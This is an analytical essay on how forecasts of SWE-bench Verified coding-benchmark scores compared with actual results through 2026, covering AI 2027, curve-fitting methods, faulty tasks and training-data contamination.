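In July, the LessWrong post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) compared the forecast with the leaderboard. The record had risen from about 65% when AI 2027 came out to 75%, half of the expected 20-point gain. Lifland mostly agreed. He replied that the scenario's dates referred to the end of each period, which made the deadline the end of August, but he doubted that the extra weeks would change the conclusion. The conclusion held, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out in August and scored about 75%.

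AI 2027's forecast of 85% was about 10 points too high, though it was made less than five months ahead. The survey's error was smaller, over more than twice the time. Aaron Staley noted in a comment on wingspan's post that a straight line through the Sonnet scores would have reached about 84% by the end of August. The curve on the logit scale gives about 81%. The forecast was therefore a little above what past progress suggested, and progress then slowed.

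One AI 2027 author later explained that the whole scenario was faster than their median expectation, and that its path was their best guess of what would happen if AI developed on that timeline. The 85% was therefore a conditional forecast, so a miss is partly evidence that the world isn't on that timeline, and not only evidence of poor forecasting.

This defence is reasonable for the scenario's events in 2027, but it helps less with a benchmark score a few months away. A commenter pointed out that few people found the predictions for 2025 radical when they appeared. The survey supports this, because the AI 2027 figure was close to what hundreds of other people already expected. On a smooth S-shaped path from o3's 71.7% to the survey's forecast of 88% for the end of the year, the score at the end of August would have been about 84%.

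### From a miss to a pace of progress

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a "pace of progress", where 1 means that things developed as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It calls progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow, giving a starting score of 72%, a forecast of 85% and a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

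The simplest way to turn these scores into a pace is to divide the actual gain by the forecast gain:

pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

Progress on this benchmark was therefore about a fifth as fast as in the scenario. If the scenario's score rises in a straight line from 3 April to 31 August, it reaches 74.5% after 29 of the 150 days, which is again a ratio of 0.19. On the logit scale, the ratio is slightly lower, at 0.16.

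The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs because both gains are small. The leaderboard's 75.2% from July was 0.7 points higher than the score used in the calculation, and substituting it raises the pace from 0.19 to 0.25. A later score raises the pace further. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in late November, after about 235 days, while the straight-line scenario reaches that score after 103 days, which gives a pace of 0.44.

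#### The starting score again

The starting score of 72% is presumably o3's 71.7%, the best-of-five score that Dean and Lifland had excluded from the survey. The final score of 74.5% came from a single attempt, so comparing the two makes progress look slower than it was.

Staley had raised this problem in July 2025. He wished the authors had said what they thought the record was, because a gain of 15 points in a few months is a very different forecast from a gain of more than 22. The table shows the pace up to the end of August for consistent and inconsistent choices.

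| Scores compared | Start | Best by end of August | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's figures | 72% | 74.5% | 13.0 | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Official leaderboard | 65.4% | 75.2% | 19.6 | 9.8 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic models, one attempt | 62.3% | 74.5% | 22.7 | 12.2 | 0.54 |
| Anthropic models, several attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 14.7 | 9.9 | 0.67 |
| Leaderboard start, several attempts at the end | 65.4% | 80.2% | 19.6 | 14.8 | 0.76 |

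In the three rows that compare scores of the same kind, progress was between a half and two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. The authors' figures understated progress, which made their forecast look worse than it was. The last row overstates progress because it compares a leaderboard score with a later score from several attempts, but even there progress was a quarter slower than in the scenario.

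#### The overall figure of 65%

The SWE-bench score was one of 15 numerical predictions. The plain average of their paces was 0.75 and the median was 0.84. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the authors considered less central, so they combined the predictions within each category first and then across categories. That gave a pace between 0.58 and 0.66, which they summarise as roughly 65%. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project confirmed that the cutoff was exactly the end of 2025, so models from early 2026 did not count.

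The authors use the overall pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In AI 2027, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimate mid-2028 to mid-2030.

One benchmark can't support such a calculation. The same division would move the start of that period from the beginning of 2027 to 2034 with a pace of 0.19, but only to late 2027 with 0.67. The difference comes entirely from which attempts count on a test of 500 bug fixes. In July 2025, Wingspan similarly doubled all of the scenario's durations because scores had risen half as much as expected, and rightly called the result highly speculative.

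The same review gives a very different result for another measure of coding ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. This length grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central version of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of a faster curve that they had originally published by mistake. If models were learning to do longer tasks about as quickly as expected, the slow rise on SWE-bench Verified may reflect the benchmark's last remaining tasks more than coding ability in general.

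### Should several attempts count?

Some readers of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* objected that Anthropic had already reported 80.2% in May. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post from early October, argues the point in more detail. It counts Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% on 29 September and calls the forecast remarkably close, at three points too high and off by one month.

The post's author argues that a benchmark measures what AI can do, regardless of cost. A year earlier, no amount of spending could have produced a score of 82%, so the result shows a real gain in ability. AI 2027 gives this argument some support, because its footnote is about coding agents, and an agent can reasonably try several solutions before submitting one. Anthropic's system also followed the most important rule by choosing among its attempts without seeing the hidden tests, so its score is not a pass@k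 score.

Staley disagreed for several reasons. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts the model had made, and the company had used up to 256 on a different benchmark. That many attempts could cost more than a human engineer, which would break the kind of limit the survey set. The scoring model that picks the best attempt might also work well only on the projects in SWE-bench. The official leaderboard did not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% when AI 2027 came out, so its authors probably did not have scores of this kind in mind.

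The last objection is less convincing now. The forecasters' own later grading gives a starting score of 72%, above 70.3%, so they evidently did not start from the leaderboard. The objection about cost is stronger, but settling it requires knowing the number of attempts.

Staley's best argument is that if scores from several attempts count at the end of the forecast period, they must also count at the start. That starting score was 70.3%, so the forecast of 85% required a gain of about 15 points in five months, or 3 points a month. The actual gain by the end of September was about 12 points in six months, or 2 points a month. Progress was a third slower than forecast, even on the measure that the defenders preferred.

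Progress was also slowing. Between May and September, the best score from several attempts rose only from 80.2% to 82%. Staley calculated that reaching 85% at that rate would take almost seven more months. The post's author accepted that progress on this benchmark was behind the scenario, but doubted that a delay of 25% to 33% was significant.

A shortfall of three points can mean a delay of more than one month, because each point is harder to gain near the top of the benchmark. The official result was still 80.9% at the end of December 2025. CodeSOTA dates the first score above 90% to April 2026, so a system had passed 85% by then. If none had done so before the end of 2025, 85% was reached four to eight months late on a forecast made five months ahead, which is about 0.4 to 0.55 times the forecast pace.

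The forecast of 85% would have been too high even if the survey's rules had allowed pass@8 scores. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that its codex-1 model had a pass@8 score of 83.86%.

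## Forecasts made by fitting curves to past scores

In February 2025, a month after the AI 2025 survey closed, Govind Pimpale, Axel Højmark, Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which used formulas instead of a poll to forecast SWE-bench Verified scores. They worked at MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They predicted that in January 2026 the best systems would score 87%, one point below the survey's median, and that models with a simple scaffold would score 54%. The first forecast was somewhat too high and the second much too low.

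### From a date to a score in two steps

The method uses a straight line to predict how capable the best model will be on a given date. It then converts that capability into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In simple notation:

Elo = a + b × date

score = σ(c × (Elo − d))

Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the better answer. As in chess, only the differences between ratings matter, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. In the formulas, b is how many points the best rating rises each year, d is the rating at which a model solves half of the tasks, and c sets how steeply the score rises. σ is the same function that Ho and colleagues use.

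Suppose the best model has a rating of 1,300 today, the best rating rises by 100 points a year, d is 1,350, and c is 0.01. Today's score is then σ(0.01 × (1,300 − 1,350)) = σ(−0.5), or 38%. A year later the rating is 1,400 and the score is σ(0.5), or 62%. After two years the score is 82%.

Each year in this example adds exactly 1 to the logit. Fitting a sigmoid directly to scores and dates would give a curve of the same shape, but using Elo lets each step draw on different data. The straight line can include leading models that nobody has tested on SWE-bench Verified, and the sigmoid can include weaker models that were never the best of their time. This matters because there are few leading models, and the researchers had tested only 17 models on SWE-bench Verified with their own scaffold.

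### How the method did on other benchmarks

Before forecasting, Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods by fitting each one to earlier models and checking its predictions for later ones. Each method used either the release date or the amount of computing used in training to predict the score, either directly or through one of two intermediate measures, Elo and PC-1. PC-1 is a weighted combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with weights that capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

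The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the three methods that start from a date. This error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count heavily.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Date to PC-1 to score | 8.2 points |
| Date to Elo to score | 9.5 points |
| Date to score | 12.5 points |

PC-1 did best, but it requires scores on the same benchmarks for every model, and developers of leading models often don't publish those scores. Elo ratings are public for most of these models, so the researchers chose Elo. Training compute figures are also scarce. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found none for 19 of the 27 closed models in the sample, including all those from 2026.

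The six benchmarks tested instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, but not coding. Their scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ran every model in the same way. SWE-bench Verified had too short a history for a similar test, and the researchers had run only 17 models on it.

The backtest is a good reason to prefer Elo to dates alone, but weak evidence that the method works for SWE-bench Verified. Models answer the leaderboard's questions under fixed conditions, whereas the scaffold can nearly double a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, and neither formula includes the scaffold.

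### The forecasts of 54% and 87%

The researchers fitted two separate curves to account for differences in scaffolds. They based the low forecast on their own results from the 17 models, all run with the same simple scaffold. They based the high forecast on the best public leaderboard results, where developers had put much more effort into elicitation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with the simple scaffold, while the best public system built on it scored 62.2%, a gap of 29 points, or 1.2 on the logit scale. For January 2026, the forecasts from the two sets of data were 33 points apart, or 1.7 on the logit scale, which implied that elaborate scaffolds would matter even more by then.

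Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90%. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which works like this:

1. Draw a new set of data points at random from the original set, so that some points appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit both formulas to the new set.
3. Record the date when the resulting curve reaches 90%.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

The interval covers the middle 95% of the recorded dates. The estimate for the high forecast was around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The estimate for the low forecast was January 2028.

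A bootstrap measures how much a forecast depends on the particular models in the data. It assumes that the formulas are right and the trend continues, so it leaves out the chance that a new training method will speed up progress or that faulty tasks will hold scores down. The researchers thought their small sample called for a lot of uncertainty.

### How good was the high forecast?

The best published single-attempt score at the start of January 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, from November 2025. But the researchers had fitted the high curve to leaderboard results, so a leaderboard score is a closer match. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) lists 107 of the 119 systems on the official leaderboard. The highest score among those 107 is 79.2%, from an agent that the software company Sonar built on Claude Opus 4.5 and submitted in December 2025.

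| What counts | Score | Score minus forecast | On the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, several attempts | 82% | −5.0 points | −0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | 80.9% | −6.1 points | −0.46 |
| Sonar's agent on the leaderboard | 79.2% | −7.8 points | −0.56 |

The forecast was therefore 5 to 8 points too high, depending on which score is used. The survey's forecast of 88% was off by about as much, so the formulas were not clearly more accurate than the best guesses of several hundred people.

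The forecast of when scores would reach 90% was much more accurate. The first score above 90% came in April 2026, about a month after the estimate and well inside the interval. The Metaculus median from the same month as the paper was seven months too early.

The same curve was 6 points too high in January and almost exactly right in the spring because progress was uneven. The best score rose by 0.95 on the logit scale in the 11 months from December 2024 to November 2025, and then by at least 0.75 in about five months. A smooth curve can't follow a slow year and a sudden jump, but it can still end up in the right place. The accurate date is only one result, and it was partly due to that jump.

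### Which scaffold is a fair match for the low forecast?

The low forecast needs a result from a simple scaffold that works the same way for every model. The best candidate is mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines of Python that the SWE-bench team introduced in July 2025. The model gets a command line and a description of the problem, then repeatedly issues a command and sees the output. SWE-bench uses it for a separate "bash only" ranking, so that differences in score reflect the models and not the software around them. The team states on its page for the Verified set that it doesn't tune the set-up for higher scores. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, counted 48 mini-SWE-agent entries on the leaderboard.

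*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores from mini-SWE-agent with those that developers reported from their own scaffolds:

| Model | Released | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |
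| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 points |

The developer's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers only 489 of the 500 tasks. If the model failed the other 11, its score on all 500 would be 62.3%.

By this measure, the forecast of 54% was 20 to 23 points too low, or about 0.9 to 1.0 on the logit scale. The researchers' curve goes from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, a rise of roughly 1 a year on that scale, so models with a simple scaffold were about a year ahead of the curve. They were still about a year ahead in mid-2026, when *From Question Answering to Task Completion* listed GPT-5.5 at 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent.

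The forecast was soon out of date. Apollo Research posted the paper on 24 February 2025, the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. That model later scored 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, 1.2 points below the forecast for January 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, passed the forecast with 58.4%, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026).

#### Adjusting for a better scaffold

Part of the error could come from mini-SWE-agent being better than the researchers' own scaffold. A third set-up, which gives the model a shell and editing tools, allows a rough check. Johnson and Helm list a score of 49.0% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this set-up, compared with 33% in the researchers' runs.

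With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, this third set-up scored 63.2% and 72.4%, beating mini-SWE-agent by about 0.4 on the logit scale. If the same difference applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent would have scored about 39% or 40% with that model, which is 6 or 7 points above the researchers' result, assuming they used the same version. Taking this advantage away from the November 2025 models lowers their scores to about 68% to 72%, and the forecast would still be at least 14 points too low.

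#### Weaker set-ups

A much weaker scaffold would lead to the opposite conclusion. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 random SWE-bench Verified tasks with two scaffolds. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 54% with SWE-agent, which is designed for fixing code, but only 6% with a general-purpose scaffold.

The paper's abstract says the low forecast is for "non-specialized" agents, which literally includes agents with a general-purpose scaffold. But the forecast came from runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33%, so the scaffold in those runs was evidently far better suited to the benchmark than one with which a newer model scores 6%.

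The highest score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is exactly 54%. This is weak support for the forecast, because the sampling error with 50 tasks is about ±14 points and the newest models listed were from August 2025. Claude Opus 4 scored 50% on the 50-task subset but 73.2% on all 500 tasks using the set-up with shell and editing tools.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates how far a poor set-up could reduce a modern model's score. It starts with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and applies nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%. The result is an illustration, because only three of the nine reductions come from measurements on SWE-bench Verified and the other six are estimates from related tests. It still shows that "low elicitation" has no natural lower limit, so a forecast for a simple scaffold needs to specify the scaffold.

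In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own simple scaffold, along with its test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly when it retested key models. A forecast tied to this scaffold could have become more or less accurate even if no new model had been released.

### Were the forecasts too conservative?

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for inference scaling, in which a model uses more computing power while working on a problem, for example by reasoning at greater length. Nearly all the models in their data predated inference scaling. Some of the researchers thought even the high forecast was too conservative.

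The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was right, but the high one was wrong. The high forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was too conservative, at 66% compared with the 82% that the best system reached by the end of 2025. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was 0.73 with a simple scaffold, and the best result was 1.13. That comparison is less fair because the best result may have involved much more elicitation.

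Both SWE-bench errors arose because the curves implied that the benefit from elaborate scaffolds would grow, but it shrank. An elaborate system nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, whereas Anthropic's own scaffold added only 4 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score with a command line. Newer models could plan their work, search a project and check their changes without special software. This greatly raised scores with simple scaffolds and left less for elaborate scaffolds to add.

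Inference scaling probably contributed to this, but longer reasoning was not enough by itself. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved none of the 50 tasks with SWE-agent, while DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length, solved 24%. o4-mini scored 54% at low reasoning effort and 50% at high, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. Training on tasks that require tools, which the researchers had also mentioned in their warning, seems at least as important.

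The sigmoid may also have failed because Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which answers people prefer, and a model can get better at fixing software without its chat answers becoming more popular. The same Elo rating would then correspond to a higher SWE-bench score than it did in 2024. Comparing the predicted ratings for January 2026 with the actual ones would help distinguish this problem from an error in the straight line.

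### An earlier extrapolation on LessWrong

A commenter on *Introducing Devin*, a LessWrong post about Cognition's coding agent, fitted a polynomial to SWE-bench scores by model release date. Extrapolating this fit, which the commenter called "very naive", gave a score of at least 80% by November 2025.

The comment was a reply to a reader who had bet a friend, at even odds, that an agent would score at least 80% within six months of Devin's release in March 2024. The forecast probably dates from August 2024, about 15 months before its target date, because the commenter mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June, and the reader answered that the bet had a month left. The reader lost the bet and later advised understanding a benchmark deeply before betting on it.

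The commenter wrote only "SWE-Bench", which in August 2024 most naturally meant the original benchmark, since the Verified set had just come out. Another reader in the thread thought 80% was probably above the highest possible score on the original, because some tests require a function name that the task never mentions. The reader who lost the bet later agreed that it had probably been impossible to win.

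The forecast was correct on SWE-bench Verified, since Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% with a single attempt in late November 2025. But it narrowly missed on the official leaderboard, where the highest entry that Johnson and Helm list was still at 79.2% in early December.

#### Was it right for the right reason?

The commenter didn't publish the data or the degree of the polynomial, so nobody can repeat the calculation. Polynomials are also a poor choice for this kind of forecast, because they have no upper limit and a small change in the data can reverse the result.

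Records on the full benchmark illustrate the problem. A quadratic curve passes exactly through any three points, here the records from October 2023 (1.96%), March 2024 (13.86%) and August 2024, with or without Cosine's unofficial result for Genie:

| Score used for August 2024 | Quadratic forecast for November 2025 |
|---|---|
| 19.75% (official record) | 1% |
| 30.08% (Genie) | 105% |

In the first case, growth slows between the two periods, so the curve peaks and then falls back almost to zero, which a record score can't do. In the second case, growth speeds up and the curve passes 100%. The commenter's curve was different because it used model release dates and perhaps more scores, but it had the same weakness.

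Plotting scores by release date also hides the effect of scaffolds. The large gain from building SWE-agent around GPT-4, for example, looks like progress in the models.

The commenter also gave reasons for expecting fast progress. One was that better models would need fewer of the elaborate prompts that agents relied on in 2024, and the results from mini-SWE-agent strongly support this. Another was that work on scaffolds would bring greater returns with each new model, but the opposite happened. The commenter was right about the score and one important cause, though the calculation deserves little credit.

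### Later curves

Later versions of the two-step method replace Elo with other measures of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated a single capability score from many benchmarks, an approach also used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, a rate that would add 1.65 units by October 2028. They suggest using the trend to forecast scores on individual benchmarks, especially those with few results so far.

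In their own check, a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast, made five months later, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The two checks cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that scores on this benchmark rose more slowly in 2025 than general ability did.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to the best scores over time and estimated the ceiling from the data. The best fit for HumanEval was a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and levels off slowly. Its estimated ceiling was 104%, which is impossible. The paper interpreted this as a sign that HumanEval had not yet saturated, even though the best scores were already close to the maximum. A ceiling is hard to estimate when scores have only just begun to level off. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge,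 a Gompertz curve fitted almost as well as the standard S-curve.

Predicting a score is much easier once a model exists. Johnson and Helm estimated a new system's ability from its results on a few SWE-bench Verified tasks, then used a sigmoid to convert that estimate into a full score. With 20 random tasks, the average error was 4.8 points, even when the data included no model from the same family, compared with 13.9 points for guessing the average score of the other systems. A sigmoid can therefore work well on this benchmark when it starts from a direct measurement of ability, but a forecaster working a year ahead has to predict the ability too.

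Costa argues that any dated forecast of this kind is a forecast about a particular version of a test and the way people run it. For example, version 1 of SWE-bench's simple scaffold read the model's commands from its written answers, while version 2 has the model issue them through a standard tool interface. The developers caution that scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

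## How high SWE-bench Verified scores could go

Faulty tasks limit how high benchmark scores can go, so a forecast near the top of the scale is partly a forecast of how many tasks are faulty. Estimates available to forecasters in 2025 put the limit for SWE-bench Verified between 90% and 97%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that seemed to put it at about 84%, below the AI 2025 survey's median forecast of 88%, but a model scored 93.9% six weeks later.

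### Estimates before the audit

Epoch AI thought it likely that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were faulty, or 25 to 50 tasks. In a separate review of the benchmark, it called the error rate relatively low. That rate included tasks that were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve.

A trader on Manifold considered the possibility that 3% or 7% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, which would be 15 or 35 tasks. A system that fails every faulty task can still reach 90% if it fails at most 35 other tasks at the 3% rate, or 15 at the 7% rate.

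The models Epoch AI evaluated had together solved 87% of the 484 tasks it runs, leaving about 63 unsolved. Even if 10% of the 484 tasks were faulty and no model had solved any of those, about 15 of the unsolved tasks would still be valid.

### OpenAI's audit

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks (27.6%) that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, twice as many as in the original screening. Another team checked every fault they reported.

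The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. OpenAI gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Result of the review | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

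One of the narrow tests belongs to a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's class diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name isn't in the issue, so a solution that draws the diagrams correctly but gives its function a different name fails as soon as the tests start.

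The tests for one SymPy task cover issues that the task description leaves out. The task concerns a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The human-written fix dealt with three separate issues, but the description mentions only one, a missing solution at x = 0. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

#### The implied ceiling

The faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark:

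0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.164, or 82 of 500 tasks

If no system could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The record of 80.9% would then have been 13 or 14 tasks short of the maximum, and the faulty tasks would account for more than four-fifths of the record-holding system's failures.

But OpenAI described the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. It had selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which can include tasks that o3 solved in some runs. It also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, a system that solved them and all 418 others would score 89.8%.

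The audit also doesn't show that faulty tasks kept scores near 80% in 2025. Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, measured 75.8% for GPT-5.2 with mini-SWE-agent, or 379 of 500 tasks. If 31 of those 379 were faulty, GPT-5.2 solved 348 of the other 418 tasks and failed 70. This is only a rough check because the 31 and the 379 come from different runs, but it supports the Epoch AI reviewer's doubt that faulty tasks explained the shortfall.

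### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination. The tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the human-written fix or discussion of it.

One example is a Django task whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It had apparently learned this from material about later versions of Django, which a programmer working on the code at the time could not have read.

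To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, the human fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it could have learned only from training, and could change its approach after each turn. One judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

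All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, produced the exact change to a rule for valid usernames.

These examples prove that models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised scores. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered. Remembering a task doesn't raise the score if the model would have solved it anyway, which may be true of the username fix, since it changes only a couple of characters in each of two lines. Exposure helps most when a test requires something that the issue leaves out. OpenAI found some evidence that models that had seen a task were more likely to pass it because they knew these missing details.

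OpenAI concluded that higher SWE-bench Verified scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming ability. It stopped reporting them and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### A score of 93.9%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, reported a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The company released the model only to selected partners. The score is an average over five trials, not the best of several attempts. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%. The gain was 1.3 on the logit scale, more than the record had risen between December 2024 and November 2025.

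Mythos Preview passed about 469 or 470 tasks in an average trial. Even if it solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI had not found faulty, it must also have passed about 51 or 52 of the 82 faulty ones.

A short formula shows how this is possible:

score = (1 − f) × s + f × q

Here f is the share of faulty tasks, s is the system's success rate on valid tasks, and q is its success rate on faulty ones. The ceiling of 84% assumes that q is zero. If f is 16.4% and the system solves every valid task, q must be 63% for it to score 93.9%. If it solves 97% of the valid tasks, q must be 78%.

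Some of these passes may be luck. A narrow test rejects many correct solutions but accepts those that happen to match the human one. If a model matches it in one trial out of five, the task adds 0.2 to the average number of tasks solved.

A model can also pass by following conventions. The Pylint tests import `get_annotation` in the same line as a function called `get_visibility`. A programmer who follows that naming pattern could guess the right name, and OpenAI accepts that some models might do so. A model can pass a wide test by doing more than the issue asks. In the SymPy example, a model that checked the whole function for errors could fix all three problems without knowing the tests covered them.

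The remaining explanation is memorization. A model that learned the name `edit_only` from Django's later documentation can pass a test that an equally good programmer who had never seen the name would fail.

#### Anthropic's contamination analysis

Following conventions and checking code thoroughly are real skills, but a remembered fix doesn't help with new software. Anthropic filters benchmark material out of its training data but still saw signs of memorisation. On one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human fix and ended up with exactly the same helper functions.

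Anthropic therefore tested how much of the improvement could come from memory:

1. A Claude model compared each patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. Copied code counted as evidence if there were other ways to write it, and so did distinctive comments. The model was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A simpler program looked for comments copied word for word.
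3. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.
4. Anthropic recalculated the scores and repeated this with stricter and looser cutoffs for the estimated probability.

At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic found a substantial lead at every cutoff and concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

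The analysis is good evidence that Mythos Preview didn't get most of its lead by copying whole fixes. It is weaker evidence about the faulty tasks, where remembering a single name can be enough to pass. A model could remember `edit_only` and write the rest of the patch itself, and the result might look nothing like the human fix. The checks would probably miss this kind of memory, which can lift a score above the supposed ceiling.

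Anthropic's own results also do not rule out some effect from memorisation. When it put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell, but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models could not solve on their own.

The analysis is also limited because it compares models with each other. Opus 4.6 may have memorised tasks too, so the lead could be real even if both scores were too high. The main detector was itself a Claude model, and there was no independent record of which patches came from memory.

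Still, the jump probably reflects a large gain in ability, with memorization adding a few points. The fixes had been public for years, so earlier models could have memorized them too. Mythos Preview improved even more on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found much less contamination, and it also did better on internal benchmarks that Anthropic had kept out of all training data.

### The record up to December 2026

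Later models soon passed 93.9%. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. These are two versions of one model, and Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, the highest score a developer has published for its own model.

The last column of the table gives the smallest number of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks that each model could have passed in an average trial, assuming it solved all 418 others.

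| Model | Reported by | Developer's score | Vals AI's score | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 93.9% | – | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 95.5% | – | 59.5 |
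| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 62 |

The last column uses the developers' scores. Vals AI's 97.0% for Opus 5 would raise its minimum to 67. That score is one point, or five tasks, above Anthropic's, and the difference could easily be chance.

Companies other than Anthropic also achieved high scores. In Vals AI's final table, dated 1 September 2026, ten models from six companies scored above 90%, all using mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, although OpenAI no longer reported the benchmark.

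#### How many tasks are impossible?

Opus 5 failed 15 tasks in Vals AI's run, so at most 15 can be impossible to pass. Four of them were among the 42 tasks that would take a human engineer one to four hours, but DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42. That leaves at most 11 impossible tasks, or about 2% of the benchmark.

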